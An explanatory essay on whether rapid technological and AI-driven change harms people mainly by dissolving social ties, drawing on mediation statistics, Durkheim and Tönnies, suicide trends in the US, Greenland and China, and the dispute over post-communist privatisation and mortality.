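# Does rapid AI-driven change harm people mainly by dissolving social ties?

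## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

New technology changes what people earn, how they spend the day and whom they meet. Social ties, from family and close friends to colleagues and acquaintances, often depend on arrangements that a new technology can end, such as a shared workplace or a town with enough jobs for young people to stay. Since the nineteenth century, some sociologists and historians have held that fast economic change harms people mainly through the loss of such ties. The same question now arises about artificial intelligence, which is changing jobs and which people now talk to privately through chatbots.

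The claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, rapid change harms people's welfare mostly by dissolving their social ties. In the weak form, lost ties are only one important cause of the harm among several. Researchers measure welfare, or how well a person's life goes, through life satisfaction, mental health, loneliness and mortality. If the strong form is right, a government that fully replaces lost wages will still leave most of the harm in place.

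The economic historian Karl Polanyi made an early claim close to the strong form in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He was answering scholars who had found that English workers were, on average, better off after the factories came, and he replied that "a social calamity is primarily a cultural not an economic phenomenon". He wrote that within half a century industry had turned settled country people into migrants and wrecked the institutions they lived by. But the losses he lists include crafts, standing and self-respect as well as community, so his argument counts more against income as the explanation than for social ties. He also reasoned largely by analogy with colonised peoples and did not measure how English workers had fared.

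### Four channels

Technological change can hurt people in at least four ways, and it helps to picture each one alone.

- **Lost income.** A freelance translator loses half her clients to machine translation and falls behind on the rent. She still has her profession and her friends.
- **Lost role.** A role is a recognised position, such as a trade or parenthood, that carries duties, standing and a daily routine. A typesetter whose craft has disappeared moves to the same firm's warehouse at the same wage. He eats lunch with the same people, but nobody needs what he knows. Polanyi had this kind of loss in mind when he wrote of the pain of moving to a job at which one is less skilled.
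- **Lost ties.** A mine closes, and a miner finds the same work at the same pay in another region, a day's drive from his brother and everyone he grew up with.
- **Direct effects on the user.** A chatbot gives a man dangerous medical advice and he follows it. His job, his income and his friendships are as they were.

In real cases the channels overlap. When a factory closes, workers usually lose their wage, trade and workmates on the same day, which is the main reason the claim is hard to test.

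"Ties rather than technology" can also be a false contrast, because technology can cause harm by weakening ties. Suppose a woman used to ring her sister when she could not sleep, and now types her worries to a chatbot. The sisters drift apart and she is worse off for it. The technology harmed her through displacement of contact, which means taking the time or the occasion in which two people would have dealt with each other. *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), a World Health Organization news release, lists digital technologies among the causes of loneliness, alongside poor health and low income. So evidence that harm runs through ties does not rule out technology as the cause. The useful contrast is between harm that passes through ties and harm that would have occurred with every tie intact.

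### Measuring the share that runs through ties

Statisticians use the word mediation for the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate change. The simplest model is linear. Let *T* be the technological change (1 where it happens, 0 where it does not), *M* a measure of ties and *W* a measure of welfare:

*M* = constant + *aT*

*W* = constant + *c′T* + *bM*

The change shifts ties by *a*, and each unit of ties shifts welfare by *b*. Putting the first equation into the second gives a total effect of *ab* + *c′*. The product *ab* is the indirect effect, the part that runs through ties, and *c′* is everything else. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* gives the same model with an added equation for the total effect, and the paper on the statistical software *manymome* gives the formula for the share:

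share through ties = *ab* / (*ab* + *c′*)

On this measure, the strong claim requires a share above one half and the weaker claim requires one clearly above zero, though nobody has fixed how large a share must be to count as "important". The term *c′* combines the effects of lost income and lost role with direct effects.

In an invented example, a factory closes. A year later, its former workers see four fewer people in a normal week than workers at a similar plant that stayed open, so *a* = −4. Each regular contact is associated with an extra 0.15 points of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, so *b* = 0.15 and *ab* = −0.6. The closure lowers satisfaction by another 0.4 points in other ways. The total effect is therefore −1.0, of which 60 per cent comes through ties, so the strong claim appears to hold.

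That 60 per cent could easily be wrong. Some workers may have been depressed before the closure, and depression both keeps people at home and lowers their satisfaction with life. In the regression, part of depression's effect then appears as an effect of the missing contacts. If each contact really adds only 0.05 points and depression accounts for the other 0.10, then *ab* is only −0.2 and the true share is 20 per cent, although the total effect is unchanged. Money can bias the estimate in the same way. The OECD reports that unemployed people, and people in the poorest fifth, are around twice as likely as the general population to feel lonely.

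Even choosing at random which factories close would not solve this problem. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* explains that a mediation analysis needs four assumptions about hidden common causes, and that randomising the exposure secures only two of them. Random closures would ensure a fair comparison between closed and open plants, but not between workers who kept their friends and workers who lost them.

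A more serious problem arises when people lose their role and their ties together. In a modified example, half the laid-off workers find jobs in their old trade and lose one contact and 0.4 points of satisfaction each. The other half leave the trade and lose seven contacts and 1.6 points each. The average losses are still four contacts and one point. An analyst who compares the two halves and looks only at contacts sees six extra lost contacts go with 1.2 extra lost points, sets *b* at 0.2 and reports a share of 80 per cent. But the figures would be the same if losing contacts had no effect and losing the trade cut satisfaction by 1.2 points by itself. No statistical refinement can distinguish between these explanations unless somebody has recorded the role separately and some workers have lost their role without losing contacts, or the reverse.

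*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) discusses this situation in general terms. If losing his trade also makes a man avoid his old friends, the closure can harm him by three indirect routes: through the lost role alone, through lost ties alone, and through the lost role and then lost ties. Adding the role to the regression as if it were a background trait biases the result, because the closure changed the role. Analysts can instead treat role and ties as one bundle, which is safer but doesn't separate their effects, as a test of this claim must.

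The formula fails altogether when channels have opposite signs. Suppose the factory was filthy and ran night shifts, so that closing it raises satisfaction by 0.5 points through better sleep and health, while lost ties still lower it by 0.6. The total effect is −0.1, and the "share" due to lost ties is 600 per cent. If the gain were 0.6, the total would be zero and the share undefined, although the lost friendships would hurt just as much. *Roles of Psychosocial Factors on the Association Between Online Social Networking Use* found a similar pattern when it followed 4,237 adolescents and related changes in their use of social networks to changes in depressive symptoms. Conflict with mothers and low social confidence together accounted for about a quarter of the link. But the link grew stronger once the analysis accounted for friendship quality and support from friends and family, which suggests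 that better relationships had been masking part of it.

Poor measurement, by contrast, usually biases results against the claim. Schuler and colleagues calculate that if a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, which researchers often accept, a linear model will understate the indirect effect by about 20 per cent. In the original factory example, that reduces 60 per cent to 48, so the strong claim fails because of the survey's quality. Schuler and colleagues also cite a review which found that more than half of mediation studies measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time, which leaves open whether loneliness led to unhappiness or the reverse.

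### Four tests

The share is easy to get wrong, so the better evidence often comes from cases where the channels don't change together. Four kinds of comparison are useful.

In the **compensation test**, researchers check whether the harm remains after people's lost income is replaced, for instance through severance pay or insurance. If the harm disappears, that counts against the strong claim, because money does not replace lost workmates. However, poverty can itself make people lose friends, so the money may also preserve some ties. If the harm persists, lost income does not fully explain it, but the test cannot show whether the rest comes from the loss of role, ties or something else.

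The **growth test** is whether rapid change does harm even where incomes are rising. Polanyi's puzzle about the Industrial Revolution has this form. Harm amid growth would show that rapid change can do harm without a fall in average income, though an average can hide many people who became poorer. It would not rule out rival explanations. Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist, explained such harm partly by anomie, a state in which shared norms no longer regulate what people expect and want. Someone with plenty of friends can still suffer from it. If fast growth did no harm anywhere, it would be hard to argue that speed alone breaks ties that people depend on.

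In the **buffer test**, researchers check whether people or places with stronger ties suffer less from the same shock. A positive result does not prove the claim. Schuler and colleagues distinguish a mediator, which the cause changes and which passes the effect on, from a moderator, which makes the effect larger or smaller. Their example of a moderator is social support, which can weaken the link between depressive symptoms and suicidality. Similarly, a worker laid off when a plant closes may cope better because he has a close family, even if the closure left his family ties intact and all the harm came from lost wages. A positive result does show that ties matter to people under strain, so a change that also destroyed those ties would do more harm. If the strong claim is true, people with stronger ties may even suffer more, since the workers with the most friends at the plant have the most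 to lose when it closes.

Buffering also means that the formula for the share can give two different answers. Suppose a contact is worth 0.10 points to someone in work and 0.15 points to someone who has just lost a job. The four missing contacts then account for 40 per cent of the one-point loss if each is valued at 0.10, and 60 per cent if each is valued at 0.15. Both figures are legitimate, and the strong claim's threshold lies between them.

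The **restoration test** is the only one of the four that can directly separate the effect of losing ties from the effect of losing a role. People regain either the role without their old companions or social contact without the role, and researchers check whether their welfare recovers. Recovery after contact alone would be good evidence for the claim, while recovery after a new role among strangers would count against its strong form. A failure to recover is harder to interpret, because new acquaintances may be a poor replacement for old ones and some damage may outlast its cause.

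### Do ties affect health at all?

All of this assumes that *b* is not zero. The best-known evidence comes from *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010), which pooled 148 studies covering 308,849 people, followed for an average of seven and a half years. People with stronger relationships had odds of survival 1.5 times those of people with weaker ones. At that ratio, if 71 in 100 people with weak ties were alive at the end of a study, about 79 in 100 with strong ties would be. The analysis left out deaths from suicide and injury, so it mainly concerns disease.

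The result depended a good deal on how researchers measured ties. Living with others gave an odds ratio of 1.19, with a margin of error that just included no effect. Broad measures of social integration, meaning how firmly a person is attached to family, groups and community, gave 1.91. They combine such things as marriage, the size of a person's network and participation in it, so they count roles as well as relationships. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues suggest that networks may protect health partly by giving people meaningful roles. The strongest result in this literature therefore does not show an effect of ties as distinct from roles. The ranking of measures also changes between studies. *Loneliness as health risk*, a German review, cites a later meta-analysis that put the increase in the likelihood of death at 29 per cent for social isolation, 26 per cent for loneliness and 32 per cent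 for living alone.

Loneliness is the felt gap between the relationships a person has and those they want, while social isolation is having little contact with others, whether or not it hurts. WHO's *From loneliness to social connection* (2025) estimates that one person in six felt lonely between 2014 and 2023, and attributes 871,000 deaths a year to loneliness for 2014 to 2019. By WHO's figures, about 24 per cent of people in low-income countries feel lonely, compared with 11 per cent in high-income ones. This is some evidence against a simple claim that technical progress deprives people of company, although poverty and ill health could explain much of the difference.

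The obvious objection to the mortality figures is that illness can cause both isolation and early death. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues answered that most of their studies began with ordinary community samples and that initial health made no clear difference to the result. They conceded that causality was hard to establish, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be isolated.

*Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health* (Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues, 2026) used data from UK Biobank, a very large health study of British adults, and other genetic datasets. It compared unrelated people, then siblings, which removes the influence of whatever a family shares. It then used genetic variants linked to loneliness or isolation as stand-ins for the condition itself, because illness later in life cannot alter a person's genes. Loneliness went with more depressive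 symptoms, lower life satisfaction and less sense of meaning in every analysis that could test them. Isolation had consistent effects only on happiness and meaning. The methods did not agree on any effect on heart disease, stroke or diabetes, and the genetic estimates for death were too imprecise to show whether there was an effect. Depression also raised loneliness, so the objection that poor health causes loneliness was partly right.

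Loneliness and isolation were weakly correlated in the Biobank data, at 0.13. A technology could cut the hours people spend together without making many of them lonely, or make them lonely without cutting those hours, so a study that measures only loneliness or only isolation could miss the effect.

Trials of support programmes provide weaker evidence for the claim. Smith, Workman and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of psychosocial support interventions on survival in inpatient and outpatient healthcare*, pooled 106 randomised trials with 40,280 patients. Among the trials that counted survivors at a fixed date, programmes that encouraged healthy behaviour improved the odds of survival by 35 per cent, while programmes offering social and emotional support had no effect (an odds ratio of 1.01). A smaller group of trials measured survival time, and most of these focused on social or emotional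 support. They found a benefit, but it was smaller and not statistically significant when the comparison patients had received health information or classes. Illinykh-Bair and Smith (2026), in *Effects of Social Support Interventions on Medical Patient Survival*, found no statistically significant benefit across 14 non-randomised trials.

These trials are a limited restoration test. Of the 106 that Smith and colleagues pooled, 67 aimed to build relationships with people the patient had not known before, and only ten concentrated on the patient's family. Fifteen sessions with a support group, about the average, do not restore a lost relationship with a brother or a workmate of twenty years.

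## Did modernization weaken social bonds and raise suicide?

In the late nineteenth century, Europeans were leaving villages for cities, and early sociologists wanted to know how this affected the bonds between people. In *Gemeinschaft und Gesellschaft* (*Community and Society*, 1887), the German sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies distinguished two kinds of relationship. In a community, kinship, neighbourhood or a shared faith binds people together, and they value the relationship for its own sake. In a society, people deal with each other for some further purpose, and either party can leave once that purpose lapses. A villager who helps with a neighbour's harvest because their families have always helped each other acts as a member of a community, while a contractor who harvests the same crop for a fee does not. Tönnies found both kinds of relationship in every age, but he expected trade, cities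 and the modern state to displace community.

Émile Durkheim was less gloomy, arguing in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893) that modernization replaces one kind of social bond with another. Small traditional societies hold together because their members live and think alike, which he called mechanical solidarity. In an industrial society, people do different jobs and so depend on one another, which he called organic solidarity and thought could bind them just as firmly. He saw a danger when work changes faster than people can settle new rules for it, for instance between employers and factory workers. He first used the word anomie to describe this lack of rules.

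### Integration and regulation

In *Le Suicide* (1897), Durkheim used death records to try to explain why each society has its own fairly stable suicide rate, setting aside the motives of individuals. He explained these rates by two properties of groups, integration and regulation. People with too little social integration have few others to live for, and he called the resulting deaths egoistic suicide. When integration is too strong, some people will die for the group, which he called altruistic suicide. Regulation is the hold that shared rules have over what people expect and want, and too little of it produces anomic suicide. In a footnote, he described fatalistic suicide, which results from excessive regulation, among people whose futures an oppressive discipline has closed off. His examples included very young husbands and childless wives.

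Durkheim's concept of regulation concerns norms. Only his concept of integration is close to social ties, and it also includes roles, since his main examples were marriage and parenthood.

Durkheim expected suicide to rise in booms as well as in crises because both disrupt society's regulation of people's wants. He thought human wants have no natural limit, so society sets one through a rough shared sense of what a mason or a clerk can fairly hope for, and most people are content within it. A crash pushes some people below their accustomed level before they have learned to want less. In sudden prosperity, the old limits no longer fit, people's wants grow faster than their gains, and disappointment spreads even as everyone gets richer. Slow growth should be harmless because expectations have time to adjust. Durkheim even thought that poverty protected people by keeping their wants modest,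 and he noted that suicide was rare in poor places such as Ireland and Calabria.

Durkheim used "anomie" for a state in which people want too much because nothing limits their desires. In 1938 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the word another meaning. He used it for what happens when a culture urges everyone towards the same goal, chiefly money, but leaves many people without a legitimate way to reach it. Writers on post-Soviet mortality and on recent deaths in the United States still use the word, though neither sense means a loss of social ties.

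### Durkheim's own evidence

Durkheim used bankruptcies to gauge economic crises. Between 1845 and 1869 they grew by 3.2 per cent in an average year, but the crisis years of 1847, 1854 and 1861 brought rises of 26, 37 and 20 per cent. Suicides grew by 2 per cent in an average year and by 17, 8 and 9 per cent in those three years. The rises were not proportional, since bankruptcies rose most in 1854, when suicides rose least of the three years. Durkheim argued that hardship could not be the reason, because suicide would then fall as people became more comfortable. His counterexample was Italy in the 1870s, where wages and suicides rose together after unification.

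His best-known evidence for integration was religion. Protestant states had about 190 suicides per million people and Catholic states about 58, and he attributed the difference to the closer common life of Catholic congregations. This inference is open to what statisticians now call the ecological fallacy, which is judging individuals' behaviour from group averages. For example, a province of 900,000 Protestants and 100,000 Catholics would have a high overall rate of 190 per million if 90 Protestants and 100 Catholics killed themselves in a year. The Catholic rate would then be ten times the Protestant one, perhaps because Catholics there were an isolated minority, even though the province was mostly Protestant. Critics have also suspected officials in Catholic areas of recording suicides as accidents to spare the family.

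The evidence on families in *Suicide* is stronger because Durkheim had the age, sex and marital status of the people who had died and did not have to infer them from regional averages. Married people with children killed themselves less often than single people of the same age. However, healthier people may be more likely to marry, and a widower loses his position in life along with his companion, so the difference may not come from social ties alone.

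### Suicide in American booms and slumps

US records allow a longer check on the claim about booms. *Impact of business cycles on US suicide rates, 1928-2007* (Luo, Florence and colleagues, 2011) found that the suicide rate generally rose in recessions and fell in expansions. The pattern held in every ten-year age group from 25 to 64, but not among people aged 15 to 24 or 65 and over.

According to CDC (2011), the US suicide rate rose from 18.0 per 100,000 in 1928 to 22.1 in 1932, the highest in the series. It fell during the wartime expansion of 1939 to 1945 and again during the long expansion of 1991 to 2001, when growth was fast and unemployment low, reaching its lowest point in 2000. Agrrawal, Waggle and Sandweiss (2017), in *Suicides as a response to adverse market sentiment (1980-2016)*, also found that suicide grew more slowly in years when national output grew faster.

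Durkheim was right that suicide rises during slumps but, on this evidence, wrong that it also rises during booms. The war years are arguably a poor test, since Durkheim himself thought that great national wars pull people together and lower suicide, but the 1990s are harder to explain away. An ordinary upswing may also differ from the sudden enrichment he had in mind, but then the theory needs a threshold, set in advance, for how sudden the enrichment must be.

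The results are much weaker evidence about social ties. The link appears at working ages, which suggests that jobs matter but doesn't show how. The long trend is harder to reconcile with any claim that modernization steadily isolates people. Between 1928 and 2007, Americans moved to suburbs, bought cars and televisions, and lived further from their relatives, while suicide fell most among people aged 55 and over. Pensions and better medicine may have had a larger effect on suicide than the loss of company did.

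### Two opposite cases

In Greenland and China, large parts of the population moved from small settlements to towns within a few decades, but suicide rates moved in opposite directions. The Greenland figures below come from *Time trend by region of suicides and suicidal thoughts among Greenland Inuit* (Bjerregaard and Larsen, 2015), which compiled them from medical reports and the register of deaths. The Chinese suicide rates come from *The long-term changing patterns of suicide mortality in China* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2024), which calculated them from official death registrations. China's urban share comes from *Temporal Trends of Suicide Mortality in Mainland China*.

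| Population | Suicides per 100,000 a year, early | Suicides per 100,000 a year, later | Move to towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland Inuit | 0.5 (1951–54) | 117.2 (1985–89) | Share living in villages fell from 68% (1951) to 15% (2010) |
| Rural China | 29.65 (1987) | 5.64 (2020) | National urban share rose from 26% (1990) to 56% (2015) |
| Urban China | 10.31 (1987) | 3.52 (2020) | As above |

The Chinese rates allow for changes in the population's age and the Greenland rates do not, but no such adjustment could reverse either trend.

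### Greenland

Greenland was a Danish colony until 1953. An intensive modernization plan began in the 1950s, and Denmark sent skilled workers and rapidly built infrastructure. *Beyond geopolitics* (2026), an editorial on the country's suicide crisis, describes how people moved from small settlements to larger towns and from hunting and fishing to wage labour, which changed roles and communities within a generation. Before this, suicide was very rare. Bjerregaard and Larsen give a rate of 2.4 for 1901 to 1930 and count a single case between 1951 and 1954. *Season of birth is different in Inuit suicide victims* reports no available data for 1934 to 1950, but an epidemic in those years is unlikely. By the late 1980s about 52 people were dying by suicide each year in a population of about 45,000.

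The timing fits the claim that the breakdown of communities leads to suicide, and Bjerregaard and Larsen think it reasonable to call the link causal, though they add that little is known about the mechanism. Three features of the epidemic complicate the simplest version of the claim.

In Greenland, suicide did not concentrate in the generation of hunters who gave up their trade in middle age and moved to blocks of flats, even though they had lost both their role and their neighbours. It rose as people who had grown up after 1950 came of age. Seidler, Tolstrup and colleagues (2023), in *Time trends and geographical patterns in suicide among Greenland Inuit*, calculated a suicide rate of 387 per 100,000 for men aged 20 to 24 from 1970 to 2018. They point to what happened in childhood homes. Greenlanders who often saw alcohol problems at home, or who suffered sexual abuse, had up to four times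 the odds of recent suicidal thoughts. These experiences were most common among people born between 1970 and 1989, who grew up when drinking was at its heaviest. Their parents may well have drunk because they had lost their place in the world. If so, lost ties and roles contributed indirectly, but the registers can't show whether this happened.

Geographic differences are also hard to explain if town life caused the rise in suicide. The suicide rate in Nuuk, the capital, rose first, passing 150 in the 1980s, but then fell to around 60 from the 2000s on. In remote East Greenland it kept climbing, to about 300 in the late 1990s. Villages on the west coast began with low rates and slowly caught up with the towns. The share of village women reporting serious suicidal thoughts in the past year rose from 7 to 15 per cent between the surveys of 1993–94 and 2005–10. Bjerregaard and Larsen suggest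 that the capital modernized early and then became prosperous, while the remote districts modernized later and stayed poor, though they say their data do not directly support this.

Weaker social ties could also explain the figures for the villages, because people who stay lose neighbours when most others move away. But those who stay also have few jobs available and often only one shop, and the figures don't separate the effect of losing friends from the effect of lacking work.

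Suicide also breaks social ties by taking people from their families. *Suicide loss of a close family member in childhood* (Seidler, Tolstrup and colleagues, 2026) followed 25,663 people born in Greenland between 1983 and 2012. Children who lost their mother to suicide before the age of ten later killed themselves at 3.4 times the rate of those whose mothers were alive. The rate was 2.5 times as high for those whose mothers died of other causes, but losing a father to other causes made no clear difference. This is some of the most direct evidence in the Greenland record that losing a close tie does lasting harm, although the two figures for mothers rest on only seven and eight suicides respectively, and a mother's death takes away care as well as company. Losing a parent to suicide in early childhood explains little of the epidemic, since only 16 of the 482 people in the study who died by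 suicide had experienced it before they were ten.

The national rate has fallen since the 1980s, even as the country continued to urbanize. Seidler and colleagues put it at 81.3 in 2015–18 and attribute part of the fall to fewer children growing up amid abuse and drinking. The rate fell only among men. It kept rising among women, and the researchers have no clear explanation for that.

### China

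In China in 1987, the rural suicide rate was nearly three times the urban rate, contrary to what one would expect from Tönnies's picture of village community. Rural women had the highest rate, at 33.96 per 100,000, but it fell to 4.44 by 2020. The early records covered only about a tenth of the population, and families and officials often leave suicides unreported. Wu and colleagues still found the decline when they repeated the analysis with a second source and with a correction for missing cases.

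Jing Jun, a sociologist at Tsinghua University, thinks that leaving the village saved many rural Chinese women from suicide. Wang (2010) reports in *Who says suicide rate is rising?* that Jing argues the more than 44 million women who went to the cities for work left behind a subordinate position, family conflict and pesticide, the usual means of suicide. A rural bride generally moved in with her husband's family, where she had little standing and often little support. In studies from Sichuan, Shandong and Hubei, family conflict was behind about half of rural suicides.

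If Jing is right, the weakening of some very close ties did people good. Durkheim's theory can explain this, since a young wife under her mother-in-law's rule resembles his cases of fatalistic suicide, which he attributed to too much regulation. But if less regulation can explain both a rise and a fall in suicide, testing the theory requires independent measures of regulation, and the Chinese data contain none. Jing's main evidence is that rural suicide fell as migration grew.

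Harford (2023) compares provinces between 2005 and 2017 and finds that a 1 per cent increase in the urban share was associated with a 2.2 per cent fall in suicide, regardless of the size of the regional economy. The association was stronger for women. But this comparison has the same weakness as Durkheim's work, because provincial averages do not show whether the women who moved were the ones whose risk fell.

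Pesticide may have influenced suicide deaths among rural Chinese women more than family life did. According to *Relationship of the high proportion of suicidal acts involving ingestion of pesticides*, their rate of suicidal acts was 81.5 per 100,000 a year, similar to or below rates elsewhere. But about 10 per cent of their medically serious attempts were fatal, compared with 1 to 5 per cent among women in rich countries, because so many swallowed pesticide. If this explanation is right, the death rate was a poor measure of village women's unhappiness, both when it was high in the 1980s and 1990s and when it later fell.

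*Impact of pesticide regulations on mortality from suicide by pesticide in China* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that suicides by pesticide fell from 6.50 to 2.56 per 100,000 between 2006 and 2018, while suicides by all other methods fell from 6.20 to 4.41. The fall in pesticide suicides therefore accounts for roughly seven-tenths of the total decline.

The link to the bans is weaker than that figure suggests. After China fully banned five highly toxic pesticides in December 2008, suicide by pesticide and suicide by other methods both began to fall at almost the same pace, and a pesticide ban can't explain the fall in other methods. The end of domestic sales of liquid paraquat, a weedkiller, in July 2016 gives clearer evidence, because afterwards only the decline in pesticide deaths sped up. Rural rates had dropped most steeply between 2001 and 2005, by nearly 19 per cent a year.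 China restricted many pesticides in 2002, but it also changed how it coded deaths that year, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

Older villagers offer a rough test of how much harm migration does by separating families, since their children were the ones who left. *Elderly suicide trends in the context of transforming China, 1987–2014* reports that suicide among the elderly fell by about 61 per cent over that period, mostly in the countryside. Its explanations include money children sent home, better access to health care and pesticide control. If these are correct, the gains outweighed whatever harm the separation did.

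The separation may still do harm. *Being left-behind, mental disorder, and elderly suicide in rural China* cites a suicide rate of 34.5 per 100,000 among people over 65 in 2013–14, six and a half times that of younger people. Wu and colleagues suspect that the plight of those left behind has slowed the decline since 2006. Jing also noticed a rise in suicide among the urban elderly while Beijing was demolishing its old lanes and rehousing the residents. He blamed family quarrels over the moves, along with poor medical cover, and did not single out the loss of neighbours.

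### Control and culture among First Nations

Denmark directed much of the change in Greenland, whereas Jing's migrants were leaving households in which they had little power. A Canadian study suggests that this difference may matter. The psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde looked at youth suicide between 1987 and 1992 in 196 First Nations communities in British Columbia, which had lived through colonization and rapid change. Their study can help test whether something protected some communities from the harm of such change.

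Chandler and Lalonde scored each community on what they called cultural continuity. *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* summarizes the six markers as a claim to traditional land, some self-government, control over education, control over health care, control over police and fire services, and a building for cultural activities. Each marker was associated with a lower risk of youth suicide, and communities with more markers had lower rates. A later study covering additional years gave the same result.

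More than half of the communities had no youth suicides. Readers often make too much of this figure, because a small community can record none by chance even when its risk is high. A community with 100 young people and a very high risk of 100 deaths per 100,000 a year would average half a death over five years, so about 61 in 100 such communities would record none. The gradient across the markers is stronger evidence because it pools many small communities.

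*Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* argues that the markers may capture local autonomy or self-determination as well as culture. Five of the six concern land or power, and none measures how often people see their relatives or whether they have anyone to confide in. In their 2007 update, Chandler and Lalonde added the use of Aboriginal languages, which is closer to culture but still does not measure social ties.

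The direction of cause is also uncertain. *The RISC research project*, a study of injuries in the same province, notes that the finding is not causal. A community already free of grief and heavy drinking may find it easier to run a school or pursue a land claim. Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents*, young people whose parents thought they valued their cultural identity had no lower risk of self-harm or suicide. That study used parents' impressions of individuals, while the Canadian one looked at institutions, so the two do not directly contradict each other. The Canadian result suggests that running its own affairs helps buffer a community, but it does not show that friendship or family protected the young.

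### What follows for modernization in general

Modernization does not always raise suicide. China is a counterexample, and the American record of the twentieth century makes a general rule unlikely even for rich countries. Greenland shows that better housing, wages and hospitals do not always prevent a rise in suicide. Speed alone does not determine the outcome, since China and Greenland both changed within a lifetime but had different results.

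This evidence gives little support to the claim that rapid change harms people mostly by dissolving their ties, chiefly because almost none of these researchers measured ties. They measured towns, religions, growth rates and land claims, each of which involves several changes at once. The weaker claim, that losing ties can harm people, has better support, since the Greenland children who lost their mothers still had a higher risk as adults. But the evidence from China shows that people are glad to escape some of the bonds modernization loosens, which Tönnies's contrast leaves out. Counting broken ties is therefore not enough to measure harm.

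## Does the speed of change do harm of its own?

Many people in China and Greenland had decades to adjust to change, so places where the economy changed within a few years offer better evidence on speed. People who blame harm on "rapid" change can mean three different things by the word.

People who say that faster change does more harm may mean that it causes a larger loss in a given period. A town that sheds 500 jobs this year has lost more by December than a town that sheds 50. If speed matters only in this way, slowing the change just postpones the harm, and two towns that eventually lose the same number of jobs will suffer equally.

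People who say the speed of change does harm of its own may mean that it leaves less time to adapt. A printer with five years' warning can save, retrain or move before losing the job. On this view, the same loss does more harm when it comes quickly, and the extra harm should fade once people have adjusted.

Or they may mean that many people lose out at once and so cannot help each other. A worker who loses his job can normally borrow from his brother or hear of a vacancy from a friend. If all three lose their jobs in the same week, they may stay on good terms but have nothing to offer each other. Harm to each person should then grow with the number of neighbours who also lose out, and help from outside the town should matter most. This meaning is closest to the claim about social ties, although here the ties survive and lose only their usefulness.

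The table shows what each meaning predicts for an invented case in which 500 people lose their jobs.

| Comparison | Only the size of the loss matters | Time to adapt matters | Simultaneous losses matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 go in one year, or 50 a year for ten years | No difference | One year is worse | One year is worse |
| All 500 go on one day, with no notice or with five years' notice | No difference | No notice is worse | Little difference |
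| All 500 go without notice, from one small town or from all over a large city | No difference | No difference | The small town is worse |

Most research makes a comparison like the one in the top row, which can't separate the effect of time from the effect of losses happening at once. Much of it also doesn't hold the total loss equal.

### Mass privatisation and the deaths of working-age men

*The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller, 2012) reports that Russia's death rate rose by 40 per cent between 1990 and 1994, and that male life expectancy fell by nearly seven years to 57.6. Among men aged 35 to 44, the death rate rose by 74 per cent between 1989 and 1994. But *Regional mortality disparities in Central and Eastern Europe 2000–22* shows that life expectancy rose steadily from 1990 in Czechia, Poland and Slovakia, which were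 also leaving communism.

In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (2009), Stuckler, King and McKee proposed that the difference was partly due to how fast governments sold or gave away state firms. They counted a programme as mass privatisation if it transferred at least a quarter of large state enterprises to private owners within two years, through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002, adjusting for changes in income, the freeing of prices and trade, and starting conditions.

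Mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in male mortality and a 56 per cent rise in male unemployment. The researchers suggested that unemployment was one way privatisation could have caused deaths. They allowed for changes in national income, so a fall in average income doesn't fully explain the result, though the men who died may have lost more income than average.

They also ran a version of the buffer test. For each extra percentage point of the population that belonged to at least one social organisation, the estimated effect of privatisation was 0.27 points smaller. At that rate, a country with membership 40 points higher would avoid 10.8 of the 12.8 points. Where more than 45 per cent of people were members, the estimated rise was only 3.4 per cent and not statistically significant.

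This result fits the idea that people cope better with a shared shock when they have support, but it is weaker than it looks. The margin of error around the 3.4 per cent runs from −5.4 to 12.3, so it nearly includes the full average effect. Membership was also measured nationally, so the data don't show whether the men who died belonged to any organisation or had friends. In *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), a letter to *The Lancet*, the economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach point out that the link between privatisation and mortality appeared only in the former Soviet Union and not in central and eastern Europe. If membership was also higher in central Europe, its apparent effect may reflect any other difference between the two regions, including how much people drank.

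### The dispute over the country figures

Earle and Gehlbach made three changes to the original analysis. They recoded mass privatisation to match its published definition, allowed a delay of one or two years before deaths responded, and accounted for each country's long-term mortality trend. Any one change substantially weakened the correlation between privatisation and mortality, and any two removed it. When they combined a two-year delay with the mortality trends, privatisation appeared to lower mortality. Their longer paper, also titled *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (2010), found no effect on mortality across Russian regions either, and little sign that privatisation had raised unemployment.

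Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski reached a similar conclusion from the same data in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?* (2010). RFE/RL, a broadcaster that covers the region, reported Gerry's simplest objection, which was that Russia announced its privatisation programme in December 1992 and completed it in June 1994. On those dates, the programme could not have caused any of the deaths in 1992 and could have caused few of those in 1993.

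In *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist mortality?*, Stuckler, King and McKee (2010) accused both groups of "data torture" and of making biologically implausible assumptions. They also complained that some critics had taken money from organisations that supported privatisation. Stuckler told RFE/RL that the critics had the dates of key reforms wrong, and that his team had claimed only an association. Earle replied that the original paper had called privatisation a "crucial determinant", which is a claim about cause.

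The right delay isn't obvious. A man can die of alcohol poisoning within days of losing his job, but new owners need time to take over a firm and dismiss its workers. The country figures cannot settle the question when a reasonable choice of delay and trend can reverse the sign of a result. Gerry (2012), in *The journals are full of great studies*, makes the general point that national data usually fit several explanations.

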